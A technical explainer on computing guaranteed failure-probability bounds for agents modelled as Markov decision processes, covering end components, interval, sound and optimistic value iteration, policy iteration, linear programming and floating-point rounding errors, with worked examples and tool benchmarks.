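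1. Take a candidate off the list and delete every action that has some chance of leading out of it.
2. Split the remaining graph into groups within which every state can reach every other.
3. If there is only one group, it is a maximal end component. Otherwise, put each group on the list as a new candidate.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

In the "wait" example, no action leads out of the whole model, so the first round deletes nothing. The graph splits into three groups: the working state, "failed" and "finished". In the next round for the working state, the algorithm deletes "try", which can lead to "failed" or "finished". The working state and its remaining action, "wait", form a maximal end component. Without "wait", the state would have no actions left, and Haddad and Monmege would call it a trivial component, which is harmless because the process can't stay in it.

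The algorithm takes polynomial time and ignores the sizes of the probabilities. It only needs the support of each action, which is the set of successors with a probability above zero. A loop that the process leaves once in a billion steps is not an end component, although for practical purposes it may be just as bad. (If the probabilities are uncertain, it may not even be clear which loops have an exit.)

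### Repairing the minimum and the maximum

The repair depends on which failure probability the engineer wants. For the minimum, the program merges every non-trivial end component, except the failed state, into one safe absorbing state with value 0.

Merging doesn't change the minimum failure probability. Once the process is in such a component, some choice of actions keeps it there forever without failing, so the minimum from there is 0. Any rule for choosing actions in the original model can be changed so that the process stays forever in the first end component it enters. This change cannot raise the failure probability, and the changed rule has an exact counterpart in the merged model. In the "wait" example, the working state becomes safe, so the minimum is 0 without any updates.

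The same repair would be wrong for the maximum, because the program would also report 0 for an agent that can fail with probability 0.1. For the maximum, the program instead replaces each end component that has an exit with one new state, which keeps only the actions that may lead out. It merges only the components without an exit into the safe state.

This preserves the maximum because the process can get from any state in an end component to any other with probability 1, for instance by picking the component's own actions at random until it arrives. All the states therefore have the same maximum failure probability. Moving around inside the component never causes a failure, so the riskiest behaviour is to go to the exit most likely to lead to failure and take it. If that exit leads back into the component, the process can go there again. Calculating the maximum therefore doesn't require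 a record of the moves inside.

In the "wait" example, the repair deletes "wait" and keeps "try", which can exit the loop, though it usually doesn't. This leaves the original retrying agent, whose bounds do meet.

Deleting self-loops is not enough when an end component contains more than one state. Suppose the model has a quiet state (failure probability 0.1) and a busy state (0.3), and an adversary can switch the agent between them without letting it try. Neither state has a "wait" action, but together they form an end component. The repair merges them into one state with two exits, "try when quiet" and "try when busy". The maximum failure probability is 0.3 from either state, since the adversary can switch the agent from quiet to busy before it tries.

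Haddad and Monmege prove that after either repair, the failed and safe states are the only non-trivial end components left. Any other would correspond to an end component in the original model larger than the largest ones, which the program has already merged. The argument for a single fixed point and the limit on the number of updates therefore both hold.

Model checkers usually begin by finding the states whose probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. This makes the repair unnecessary for the minimum, because every end component without an unsafe state has a minimum of 0, and the search finds it. The maximum still needs the repair, because the working state's maximum is 0.1, so the search does not find that state and "wait" remains. Haddad and Monmege note that a reference work on model checking contains a false theorem on this point.

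### Reading off the worst behaviour

End components also matter to an engineer who wants to know how the worst case comes about, not only how likely it is. Picking an action that attains the maximum in each state may not produce the worst case. In the "wait" example, both actions attain the maximum, because the value of "try" is 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1 and "wait" returns to a state whose value is 0.1. An engineer who picks "wait" mistakes a behaviour that never fails for the most dangerous one. Brázdil and colleagues warn against choosing actions this way in their 2024 paper.

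Using the upper estimates to choose the worst action can give the wrong answer. In one example, one action reaches the target with probability 1/2. The other never reaches it, but keeps returning to the same state for a long time before ending in a safe state, so its upper estimate falls slowly. When the program stops, that estimate can still be slightly above 1/2, which makes the harmless action look like the worst one. Choosing by the lower estimates avoids this, because the resulting behaviour reaches the target with a probability at least as high as the lower bound.

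### When merging is not enough

Merging an end component can give a wrong answer when two players with opposite aims make the choices, as in Kattenbelt and colleagues' abstraction. Azeem and colleagues explain that the states of one end component can have different values in such a game. The player who wants to reach the worst exit may have to pass through a state where the opponent chooses, and the opponent may block the way.

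For games, the alternative to merging is deflating. The program keeps the states separate but repeatedly searches for sets of states that seem to have the same value under the current estimates. It then lowers the upper estimates in each set to the upper estimate of the best action that leaves the set. In the "wait" example, this lowers the upper estimate from 1 to 0.991 and then further, exactly as merging does. Azeem and colleagues needed a more complicated treatment to extend sound value iteration to models with end components.

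### Collapsing loops during a simulation

Finding all the end components in advance requires the whole graph, which may not fit in memory. In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014), Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues build only the part of the model that seems to matter. Their program computes the maximum probability of reaching a target, here failure, as follows.

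1. Give each state a lower estimate of 0 and an upper estimate of 1, except for states whose value is already certain.
2. Simulate a run from the starting state. In each state, choose the action with the highest upper estimate, and draw the next state at random.
3. When the run ends, go back along it from the last state to the first and update both estimates in each state on the way.
4. Stop when the starting state's two estimates are close enough. Otherwise, simulate another run.

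Any state that no simulation has visited keeps its initial bounds of 0 and 1, which are always valid. If the process is unlikely to reach such states, their wide bounds hardly affect the bounds for the starting state.

An end component can trap the simulation. In the "wait" example, the upper estimate for "try" drops to 0.991 after its first update, while the one for "wait" is still 1. From then on, the program always chooses "wait", and the run never ends.

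The program therefore interrupts any run that grows long and searches the states visited so far for end components. It treats their unvisited successors as dead ends and accepts only components that lie entirely among the visited states. Since it has the full list of actions for those states, each component it finds is also an end component of the full model. It then collapses each component into a single state and starts a new run. The trigger for the search can vary; the program in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017), for instance, searches when a run has visited the same state a set number of times.

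The 2024 paper by Brázdil and colleagues completely rewrites the 2014 version and corrects errors in it. It gives each collapsed state an extra action, "remain", which represents staying in the component forever. This action leads to the safe state, or to the target if the component contains a target state. Brázdil and colleagues prove that the maximum probability stays the same whichever end components the program has collapsed so far, so the bounds are valid even before the program has found every loop. Interval iteration is a special case in which the program collapses all the maximal end components at the start and then updates every state in each round.

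### When a partial model is enough

In the 2014 tests, the program visited about a thousandth of the states on average. For a model of a wireless network with 5.0 million states, it took half a second or less, while PRISM's ordinary value iteration, which gives no guarantee, took 83 seconds.

*Of Cores* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2019) defines an ε-core as a set of states that the process leaves with probability below ε, whatever the choices. For any target, counting only the runs that stay in the core changes the maximum probability of reaching it by less than ε. In the paper's example, an aircraft's computer suffers a hazardous memory error with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. The error triggers a recovery procedure with many states. An analyst can leave out the procedure and assume that the aircraft then crashes, and the result is off by at most 10⁻¹⁰.

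End components limit which states an ε-core can leave out. Once the process is in an end component, it can reach any of the component's states with probability 1 under some choice of actions. If the process can reach the component with probability ε or more, every ε-core must therefore contain all of the component's states. If the whole system is one end component, the only core is the whole system. Křetínský and Meggendorfer therefore weaken the requirement to a set of states that the process is unlikely to leave within n steps. Such a set can be much smaller, but it supports bounds only for a finite horizon.

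Rare failures are also difficult for simulation. On a model with 26.6 million states, changing one probability from 0.9999 to 0.0001 raised the 2014 program's running time from 11 to 67 seconds, because the simulations seldom reached some of the states that mattered. The program took less than 3 seconds in both cases when it always moved to the successor with the widest bounds instead of drawing one at random.

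Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a harder case, a protocol that fails only after three unsuccessful messages in a row and returns to the start after any success. There is no endless loop, and almost every run eventually fails. But if one message in a thousand is unsuccessful, a run takes about a billion steps on average. Their solution is to grow a search tree from the starting state and begin simulations at its leaves, so some runs start after one or two unsuccessful messages. On large models, this succeeded in more cases than simulation from the start, with little extra work.

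### Where endless loops come from in a model of an agent

Some endless loops arise only because the model merges states. Suppose a cart moves ten centimetres per step and the modeller groups its positions into boxes one metre wide. The real cart leaves each box after at most ten steps. The finite model doesn't record where in the box the cart is, so at each step it allows the cart either to stay in the box or to move to the next one. Choosing "stay" every time gives an end component in which no real cart could remain. Bacci and Parker's bounds avoid the problem because they have a finite horizon.

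A false loop of this kind distorts the minimum much more than the maximum. Adding "wait" to the retrying agent left the maximum at 0.1 but lowered the minimum from 0.1 to 0. An engineer who needs only an upper bound on the risk can therefore often tolerate false waiting. False loops through several boxes are worse for the upper bound, because every state in the component then gets the maximum of the component's most dangerous exit, as in the quiet and busy example.

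Other loops represent real delays, such as a website that doesn't respond, a door that stays shut, or a pedestrian who stands in front of a robot for as long as they like. If the modeller gives each delay a probability below 1 of continuing, the loop ends eventually and there is no end component. Without such a probability, the delay is a nondeterministic choice, and the model includes an environment that stalls forever.

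In the "wait" example, the whole range from 0 to 0.1 comes from allowing endless waiting, which may not be realistic. If every delay must end, the failure probability is exactly 0.1, however long the delays are. A modeller who knows that no delay lasts more than ten steps can remove the loop by adding a counter to the state. Counting every step of the run, up to some limit b, removes all endless loops before the limit, but it multiplies the number of states by b + 1 and changes the question to one with a finite horizon.

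### Is an agent that loops forever safe?

By the definition of failure probability, an agent that loops forever without reaching an unsafe state is safe. For example, a robot that stands still in an empty corridor never hits an obstacle, so its failure probability is 0. The minimum repair depends on this convention because it counts every such loop as safe.

The convention seems right to me as a definition of safety, but it makes a low failure probability easy to achieve.

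An agent that always waits has probability 0 of failing and probability 0 of finishing, whereas the retrying agent fails with probability 0.1 and finishes with probability 0.9. An engineer should therefore also bound the probability of finishing. In the model with "wait", the minimum probability of finishing is 0, so checking a requirement that the agent finish in at least 80 per cent of runs would reveal the stalling.

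Sometimes the loop itself does harm. A drone that hovers while waiting for permission to land will eventually run out of power, but in a model without a battery it can hover forever and count as safe. The modeller can correct this by adding the battery level to the state. Hovering then always ends in a landing or a crash, and crashes count towards the failure probability.

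## How do sound and optimistic value iteration reach tight bounds faster?

Once a model has no endless loops left, interval iteration can reach any width, but it can take a long time. The interval narrows only as runs end, and in a slow loop few runs end with each update. For the retrying agent, reaching a width of one millionth takes 1,375 updates, although one line of algebra gives the exact answer of 0.1.

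Sound value iteration uses the runs that have ended to bound the failure probability of the undecided ones. Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then proves or rejects it. Both can finish much sooner than interval iteration, though not on every model.

### Using the runs that have ended

Quatmann and Katoen introduced sound value iteration. For a Markov chain, it keeps two numbers for each undecided state s:

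- xₖ(s) is the probability of failing within k steps.
- yₖ(s) is the probability of still being undecided after k steps.

The first number is the lower estimate of ordinary value iteration. The second starts at 1 in every undecided state and 0 everywhere else, and the same kind of update then replaces each undecided state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. Each round therefore takes about as much computation as a round of interval iteration.

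A run that fails either does so within k steps or is still undecided after k steps and fails later. Let v(s) be the true failure probability from s, and suppose that it lies between l and u in every undecided state. Then

xₖ(s) + yₖ(s) · l ≤ v(s) ≤ xₖ(s) + yₖ(s) · u

With l = 0 and u = 1, these are exactly the bounds of interval iteration. Sound value iteration obtains better values of l and u from x and y themselves. Let m be the undecided state with the highest failure probability. No undecided state is riskier than m, so v(m) can take the place of u:

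v(m) ≤ xₖ(m) + yₖ(m) · v(m)

Solving for v(m) gives

v(m) ≤ xₖ(m) / (1 − yₖ(m))

State m is unknown, but the program can calculate this fraction for every undecided state and take the largest as u. By the same argument, the smallest fraction is a valid l.

The denominator of x/(1 − y) is the probability that a run has ended within k steps, so the fraction is the share of failures among those runs. It is also the failure probability of an imaginary agent that returns to the state it started from whenever it is undecided after k steps. That agent fails in the first block of k steps with probability x, in the second with probability yx, in the third with probability y²x, and so on. These probabilities sum to x/(1 − y).

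For the retrying agent, x = 0.001 and y = 0.99 after one step, so the fraction is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. There is one undecided state, so l and u are both 0.1, and both bounds equal 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.1. Azeem and colleagues compare the two methods on a chain of the same shape that stays in its loop with probability 0.98. For a precision of one millionth, interval iteration takes 682 updates and sound value iteration takes one. Sound value iteration needs only one update here however rarely the agent leaves the loop. For the slowed-down agent that leaves once in a million steps, interval iteration needs 13.8 million.

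### A loop with three states

Quatmann and Katoen's example has three undecided states. From s₀, the process moves to s₁ with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays in s₀. From s₁, it moves to s₂ with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns to s₀. From s₂, it reaches the target (here, failure) with probability 0.3, ends safely with probability 0.1 and returns to s₀ with probability 0.6. A run takes about 25,000 steps on average, and the true failure probability is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

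In a version with an extra action in s₀, the maximum is still 0.75. Ordinary value iteration with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ returned 0.7248 for this version in both PRISM and Storm. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497. Interval iteration gave a correct answer in both tools, but took roughly 300,000 iterations.

On the Markov chain, sound value iteration has the following numbers after three updates.

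| State | x (failed) | y (undecided) | x/(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0.00003 | 0.99996 | 0.75 |
| s₁ | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| s₂ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

All three fractions are 0.75, so the bounds meet and the program stops. Only 4 in 100,000 runs from s₀ have ended by then, but the fraction is already exact because every run ends from s₂, where failure is three times as likely as a safe end. The program can't stop earlier because a run from s₀ needs at least three steps to end. Until the third update, 1 − y is zero at s₀ and the fraction is undefined.

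### When the states differ in risk

The width of the interval is yₖ(s) × (u − l). In interval iteration only y shrinks, whereas here u − l can shrink as well. However, u can never fall below the highest true failure probability of any undecided state, and l can never rise above the lowest. If these two probabilities are far apart, the interval becomes tight only once y is small, just as in interval iteration.

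Sound value iteration gives a useful but much smaller saving on a variant of the retrying agent. Suppose that before each new attempt the situation becomes quiet or busy with equal probability, and that the model records which. An attempt fails with probability 0.001 when it is quiet and 0.003 when it is busy, and leaves the run undecided with probability 0.99 in both cases. The true failure probabilities are 0.199 from the quiet state and 0.201 from the busy one. After one update, the fractions are 0.1 and 0.3. After ten, the bounds for the quiet state are 0.1895 and 0.2085, while those from interval iteration are still 0.018 and 0.923. Reducing the width to one millionth takes 757 updates, compared with 1,375 for interval iteration.

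Sound value iteration helps much less on Haddad and Monmege's 21-state chain. The state next to failure has a true value of 0.75 and the state next to safety has 0.25, so u − l never drops below 0.5. Sound value iteration's interval is therefore always at least half as wide as interval iteration's. Interval iteration takes about 1,060 updates to halve the width on this chain, so sound value iteration can save at most about a tenth of the 10,548 updates.

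Quatmann and Katoen show that with the same starting bounds, their method never needs more iterations than interval iteration. Their method also works without starting bounds, which helps with averages such as the expected number of steps. In that case, x becomes the average number of steps taken within the first k. For the retrying agent, x is 1 after the first step, and dividing it by 1 − 0.99 gives the correct average of 100.

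### Why open choices need a decision value

When the model leaves choices open, x and y depend on which actions the program picks. For the maximum failure probability, it picks the action that maximizes x + y · u, which counts every undecided run as failing with probability u. As u falls, a different action may become best, and x/(1 − y) is then no longer a safe upper bound.

Quatmann and Katoen show this with a small MDP. The starting state has two actions, which can be called "try" and "detour". "Try" fails with probability 0.3, ends safely with probability 0.3 and returns to the start with probability 0.4, so always trying gives a failure probability of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. "Detour" ends safely with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads through two more states, each of which fails with probability 0.1. Its failure probability is 0.152, so the true maximum is 0.5.

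The program has no upper bound at the first update, so it picks the action that leaves more runs undecided, which is "detour" (0.8, against 0.4 for "try"). The largest fraction in any state is 1, so u = 1. At the second update, "detour" scores 0.08 + 0.72 × 1 = 0.80 and "try" scores 0.30 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.62, so it picks "detour" again. The fraction for the starting state is now 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, and the other two states have lower fractions. Taking the largest fraction as u would give an upper bound of 0.29, which is below the true probability of 0.5.

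The remedy is to calculate the value of u at which the choice of action would change. At the first update, "detour" scores 0.8u and "try" scores 0.3 + 0.4u. The scores are equal at u = 0.75, and "try" scores higher below that. At the second update, they are equal at u = 0.55. Quatmann and Katoen call such a value of u a decision value. The program stores the largest decision value so far and keeps u at or above it. In the example, it sets u to 0.75 after the second update, which is a valid bound.

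This limit applies for the rest of the computation. The program switches to "try" at the third update, but u remains at 0.75, so the upper bound can fall further only as runs end. Open choices can therefore reduce the advantage that sound value iteration has on Markov chains.

The lower bound on the minimum failure probability has the same problem. In an example from Azeem and colleagues, a state has two actions. The first fails with probability 0.4 and returns to the same state with probability 0.4, so always taking it leads to failure with probability 2/3. The second fails with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends safely, so the true minimum is 0.5. With the lower bound l = 0, the first action looks less risky (0.4 against 0.5), but using its fraction would raise l to 2/3, which is above the true minimum. The two actions' scores are equal when 0.4 + 0.4l = 0.5, so the program may raise l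 only to 0.25.

The original paper stated that the chosen actions must remain the best ones as the bounds change, but did not prove that they do. Azeem and colleagues prove it in about two pages.

### How much time it saves on benchmarks

Quatmann and Katoen built sound value iteration into Storm and compared it with interval iteration on 130 combinations of model and property, with a tolerance of one millionth. Sound value iteration needed fewer iterations for almost all of them and was about 20 per cent faster on average. It did particularly well on difficult models that need many iterations. When Storm solved the model one group of states at a time, sound value iteration was the fastest of the methods with a guarantee and was comparable in speed to ordinary value iteration.

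The 20 per cent gain is modest compared with the drop from 300,000 iterations to three. Most benchmark models presumably have no loop as slow as the one in that example, and there is little time to save when interval iteration already finishes quickly.

### Endless loops and games

Sound value iteration fails if the process can stay undecided forever. When the retrying agent has a "wait" action, the program picks "wait", because it keeps every run undecided and u is still 1. So y stays at 1, the fraction is never defined, and the upper bound stays at 1. Collapsing the end components beforehand solves this in an MDP, but not in a two-player game.

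The usual fix for games, deflating, lowers each state's upper estimate directly. Azeem and colleagues point out that sound value iteration doesn't store this estimate. It computes it from x, y and one shared u, and many pairs of x and y give the same result. Their method instead forces the process to leave. In each end component, it finds the exit with the highest upper estimate among those available to the player trying to reach the target, and makes that player take it. It then removes the state with that exit and repeats the search in any smaller end components among the remaining states. If the player has no exit from a component, the opponent can keep the process inside forever, so its states get the value 0.

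Forcing the best exit is not quite enough, as one of their examples shows. States A and B can each lead to the other with certainty, and each also has an exit:

- A's exit fails with probability 1/3, ends safely with probability 1/3 and otherwise returns to A.
- B's exit fails with probability 0.4, ends safely with probability 0.4 and otherwise returns to B.

At the first update, A's exit has the higher upper estimate (2/3 against 0.6 for B's), so A takes its exit and B moves to A. At the second update, the estimate for A's exit has fallen to 5/9, so B takes its exit and A moves to B. This resets A's upper estimate to B's old value of 1, undoing the earlier improvement. The two states swap roles forever, so the bounds never meet.

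Azeem and colleagues therefore add a "delay" action. If an update would raise a state's upper estimate, the state keeps its previous x and y for that step. They prove that the algorithm then ends with correct bounds for every game, and so for every MDP, with or without end components.

In a game with three undecided states, one of which has a slow probabilistic loop, the extended sound value iteration took 2 iterations and interval iteration took 685. Across Azeem and colleagues' benchmarks, the two methods needed similar numbers of iterations overall, but sound value iteration did better where probabilistic cycles slow interval iteration down. Azeem and colleagues say they wanted to understand how such methods handle cycles, not to build a faster tool.

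They also propose giving each group of mutually reachable states its own l and u, calculated only from the states that the group can reach, since a run from the group can't visit any others. This would help in ordinary MDPs. When a single l and u cover all undecided states, one slowly converging part of the model widens the bounds everywhere, and the program can't improve l or u at all while any state still has y = 1.

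### Guessing an upper bound and proving it

Ordinary value iteration is usually close to the true value when it stops, but it can't prove this. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, add the missing proof. Their program works as follows:

1. Run ordinary value iteration until its usual stopping rule applies. The result is a set of lower estimates.
2. Add the tolerance to each lower estimate to get a guess u, with no entry above 1.
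3. Update the lower estimates and the guess once. If no entry of u rises, u is a proven upper bound, and the program can stop once the interval is narrow enough.
4. If no entry of u falls, or if one drops below its lower estimate, reject the guess. Return to step 1 with a smaller tolerance.
5. If some entries rise and others fall, repeat step 3 with the updated values.

The rule in step 3 has a short proof. The lower estimates start at 0, so they are no larger than u. Because the update is monotone, updating them gives no more than updating u, which gives no more than u itself. The same argument applies to every later update, so the lower estimates never exceed u. They converge to the true failure probabilities, which are therefore also no larger than u.

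For the retrying agent, one update changes a guess of 0.095 to 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.09505. The value rises, so the program rejects the guess. One update lowers a guess of 0.101 to 0.10099, which proves that 0.101 is an upper bound.

A full run takes longer because the program must first find a good guess. With a tolerance of 0.0001, value iteration stops at update 231 with an estimate of 0.0902, and the guess of 0.0903 fails. If each failed guess halves the stopping tolerance and the next guess is still the lower estimate plus 0.0001, the eighth guess succeeds after about 710 updates. The resulting interval runs from 0.09992 to 0.10002. Interval iteration needs 917 updates to reach the same width. Optimistic value iteration is faster because it only needs a lower estimate within 0.0001 of the true value, while interval iteration also has to bring the upper estimate down from 1.

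If the update has only one fixed point and doesn't lower any entry of a failed guess, that guess is a proven lower bound, and value iteration can continue from it.

A valid upper bound may fail the test at first, so the program continues when some values rise and others fall. In the quiet-and-busy chain, a guess of 0.25 for both states is above the true values of 0.199 and 0.201. The first update changes the guesses to 0.2485 for the quiet state and 0.2505 for the busy one. Since one of them has risen, the test is inconclusive. The second update lowers both values, which proves that 0.2485 and 0.2505 are upper bounds.

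The rule also works when there are several fixed points. If the retrying agent can wait, "wait" leaves a guess of 0.101 unchanged and "try" lowers it to 0.10099. The maximum of the two is 0.101, so the guess does not rise and the program accepts it. The program does not have to remove the end component first, which interval iteration would require.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's example contains such a component, and the true maximum from the starting state is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first guess is 0.47. An update raises it to 0.476, so the program rejects it and tightens the stopping tolerance to 0.008. Five updates later, the program guesses 0.524. This guess falls to 0.519, and the program accepts it with a lower bound of 0.479. In the two states of the end component, the guess is 0.45, although the true value is 0.4. These two guesses never fall because each state can take its value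 from the other, but they don't need to fall because they are already within the 0.05 tolerance.

The 2019 algorithm might in principle run forever, although it finished on every model that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried. A later revision prevents the entries of u from rising and limits the length of each check. The revision is guaranteed to finish except when it computes the maximum failure probability in a model that still contains end components.

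Hartmanns and Kaminski compared the methods within one tool, mcsta, on 47 problems about probabilities and 47 about expected values. In most cases, optimistic value iteration took less than 50 per cent longer than ordinary value iteration, and it seldom took more than twice as long. On many of the problems where it took much longer, ordinary value iteration had given a wrong answer.

For probabilities, none of the three methods with a guarantee was clearly fastest, because preparing the model took up much of the time. When all three started from the same prepared model, optimistic value iteration was faster in all but six cases. For expected values, it was much faster than interval iteration and somewhat faster than sound value iteration.

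### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration is one of two older methods that don't approach the answer through longer and longer horizons. It starts with any rule for choosing actions and calculates the failure probability from each state of the resulting Markov chain. It then switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the model is already a Markov chain, there is only one rule to evaluate, so policy iteration only has to solve one set of linear equations.

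Linear programming treats the failure probability p(s) of each state as an unknown. For the maximum, a solver looks for the smallest values that satisfy

p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′)

for every state s and action a, with p = 1 in the unsafe states. This is the same condition that optimistic value iteration checks, since it requires that an update raises no entry. A linear programming solver therefore finds the smallest u that passes the test. For the retrying agent, the condition is p ≥ 0.001 + 0.99p, and the smallest solution is 0.1.

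In theory, linear programming should have an advantage on hard models because it takes polynomial time, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time without discounting. Hartmanns and colleagues tested whether model checkers had been relying on the wrong family of algorithms, using Storm, mcsta and ten linear programming solvers on three sets of benchmarks. They found no method that is best everywhere, but concluded that value iteration, including the optimistic version, is a sensible default.

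Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but their usual implementations are not. Hartmanns and colleagues ran them on the chain with walking and jumping, where the true minimum and maximum are 1/3 and 2/3. Storm's policy iteration was correct to within 0.01 only for arms of up to 20 states. For linear programming solvers that don't use exact arithmetic, the limit ranged from 18 to 34 states. On longer chains, these programs typically returned about 1/2 for both values. Tightening the tolerance of Gurobi, a leading solver, from one millionth to one billionth raised its limit from 18 states to 28, but every setting failed once the chain was long enough.

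Policy iteration can also magnify a small error in its intermediate results. In an example from the same paper, one action leads to failure with probability 0.1 and otherwise to safety. A second, slower action nearly always returns to the start, but with a small probability δ it ends the run, and failure and safety are then equally likely. Always taking the slower action therefore gives a failure probability of 0.5.

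Suppose policy iteration starts with the quick action, whose value is 0.1. Taking the slow action once and the quick one afterwards gives 0.1 + 0.4δ. If δ is two millionths, the difference is less than one millionth, and a solver that is accurate only to one millionth can miss it. Policy iteration then finds no improvement and stops at 0.1, with an error of 0.4.

### Which models suit which method

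Retrying is a common cause of slow loops in a trained agent's Markov chain. The undecided states may all carry a similar risk of failure, for example when the agent repeats the same task until it succeeds or breaks something. Sound value iteration is then the best of the iterative methods, because it bounds that risk using the few runs that end early. The speedup is smaller if the risk varies widely between states.

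Optimistic value iteration suits models in which runs end fairly quickly. The ordinary estimate is then already close to the true value, and one or two checks are enough to prove it. The method is also convenient when the environment can stall or wait, because the program can often leave the resulting end components in place. Removing them takes extra memory, which matters for a model with many millions of states.

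Its proof rule is especially useful for checking only whether the failure probability is below a fixed limit. For the retrying agent and a limit of 0.15, the program can use 0.15 as the guess. One update lowers it to 0.1495, which proves that the failure probability is below the limit, whereas interval iteration needs 288 updates. With many states, the same guess for every state may not satisfy the rule, so the program still needs a reasonable guess for each one.

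No iterative method is quick on models like Haddad and Monmege's chain, where a run must pass through many stages in a row and the states differ greatly in risk. On the version with jumps, the sound variants of value iteration and Storm's exact arithmetic all gave correct answers, but the sound variants took far too long once the arms were long. Exact arithmetic is slower than ordinary arithmetic, but it is probably the better choice for small models of this kind.

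## Can a computed bound be wrong although the algorithm is correct?

Yes, because the proofs behind these algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while model checkers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so most results are rounded. The usual 64-bit format, called double precision, holds about 16 significant decimal digits. It cannot store 1/10 exactly, and the nearest number it can store is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ too large. If a program returns that number as a lower bound for the retrying agent, the bound is above the true failure probability of 0.1.

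### How rounding pushes a bound past the true value

An error that small is harmless in itself, but a slow loop can magnify it. Suppose the retrying agent takes extremely short steps. In each step it fails with probability 10⁻¹⁷, finishes with probability 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ and otherwise continues, so its failure probability is still 0.1. (If a step is one cycle of a one-gigahertz processor, the average run lasts about four months.)

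The agent stays in its loop with probability 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. Just below 1, double-precision numbers are about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the program stores 1 − 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead. Sound value iteration divides the probability of having failed by the probability of having ended. After one step, this should give 10⁻¹⁷/10⁻¹⁶ = 0.1, but the program gets

10⁻¹⁷ / (1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 0.0901

Only one state is undecided, so both bounds are about 0.0901. The upper bound is ten per cent too low, but the gap between the bounds is so small that the answer looks almost exact.

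The error is smaller with less extreme numbers. If the agent leaves its loop once in 10¹² steps, both bounds are about 0.1000022. The lower bound is too high by about two millionths, which is still more than the usual tolerance of one millionth.

Double precision can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁰⁸, so it can store a tiny failure probability. The probability is lost to rounding when the program adds it to a number of ordinary size or subtracts it from such a number. This affects rare failures because the calculation usually combines their probabilities with a probability close to 1 that nothing happens.

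Rounding error accumulates over many iterations because each update rounds again and a loop preserves most of the earlier error. If each update of the original retrying agent adds an error of at most δ, the total stays below δ/0.01, or 100δ. For an agent that leaves its loop once in a million steps, the limit is a million times δ. With δ around 10⁻¹⁷, this limit is only 10⁻¹¹, so rounding has little effect on most models.

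### Wrong answers from three model checkers

Hartmanns (2021) tested current tools on a simplified version of an example from Wimmer and colleagues (2008) in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*. The process reaches the target, here failure, immediately with probability 1/2. It can also fail through three events in a row, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Otherwise it ends safely. The failure probability is therefore 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, which rounds to 1/2 in double precision.

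He asked each tool whether the probability was at most 1/2. The correct answer is no.

| Tool | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM 4.7 | Default | Yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Interval iteration, tolerance 10⁻¹¹ or larger | No |
| PRISM 4.7 | Interval iteration, tolerance 10⁻¹² or smaller | Yes (wrong) |
| PRISM 4.7 | Exact arithmetic | No |
| Storm 1.6.4 | Default, or with the "sound" option | Yes (wrong) |
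| Storm 1.6.4 | Exact arithmetic | No |
| mcsta 3.1 | Interval, sound or optimistic value iteration, or linear programming | Yes (wrong) |

PRISM gave a correct answer at a lower precision setting but a wrong one when more precision was requested. Interval iteration in mcsta returned the interval [0.5, 0.5], which excludes the true value.

The example shows that an algorithm with a soundness proof can return a false bound, although a difference of 10⁻¹⁸ is too small to justify redesigning an agent. The events need not be one-in-a-million. A chain of nine events, each with probability 0.01, also gives 10⁻¹⁸, and Hartmanns notes that such chains of repeated attempts are fairly common in models of communication protocols.

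### Rounding the bounds outwards

His remedy is to control the direction of rounding. Processors normally round to the nearest number they can store, but the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic also lets a program choose to round down or up. The modified interval iteration rounds down when calculating a lower estimate and up when calculating an upper one. It converts each transition probability from a fraction to a floating-point number twice, once rounding down and once rounding up.

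Rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up restores the guarantee, because a valid bound stays valid when it is moved outward. The program also rounds the width of the interval up, so that it doesn't stop too early, and returns both bounds instead of the midpoint. On the test example, every version with directed rounding returned "unknown", which is correct when the limit lies inside the interval. None of the three tools appeared to check for that case, however.

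Directed rounding can keep the bounds from meeting. For the agent with the extremely short steps, the probability of staying in the loop rounds up to 1, so the upper estimate never falls below 1. The program therefore also stops when an update changes nothing, and returns the current interval, which may be wider than the user asked for.

The extra time needed to control the rounding direction depends heavily on the hardware. Hartmanns compared 28 versions of interval iteration on 31 benchmarks. Changing the rounding direction through C's standard function made the program drastically slower on Windows. Using processor instructions directly reduced the slowdown to a factor of about two on an Intel laptop. The slowdown almost disappeared with the newer AVX-512 instructions, which each specify their own rounding direction.

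On older processors, the program can switch rounding direction less often by updating all the lower estimates first and then all the upper ones. Haddad and Monmege's chain with 41 states needs about 7 million rounds, so switching twice for every state in each round means over 500 million switches, compared with 14 million with separate passes. However, even without directed rounding, separate passes took up to twice as long as a combined pass, probably because the program uses the processor's memory less efficiently.

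### Avoiding rounding altogether

A program can also store every number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length. The results are then exact, but the fractions can become very long. The retrying agent's lower estimate after k updates, 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ), has 2k + 1 decimal places. By update 1,375, when the interval is one millionth wide, the estimate has 2,751 decimal places, although the answer is 1/10.

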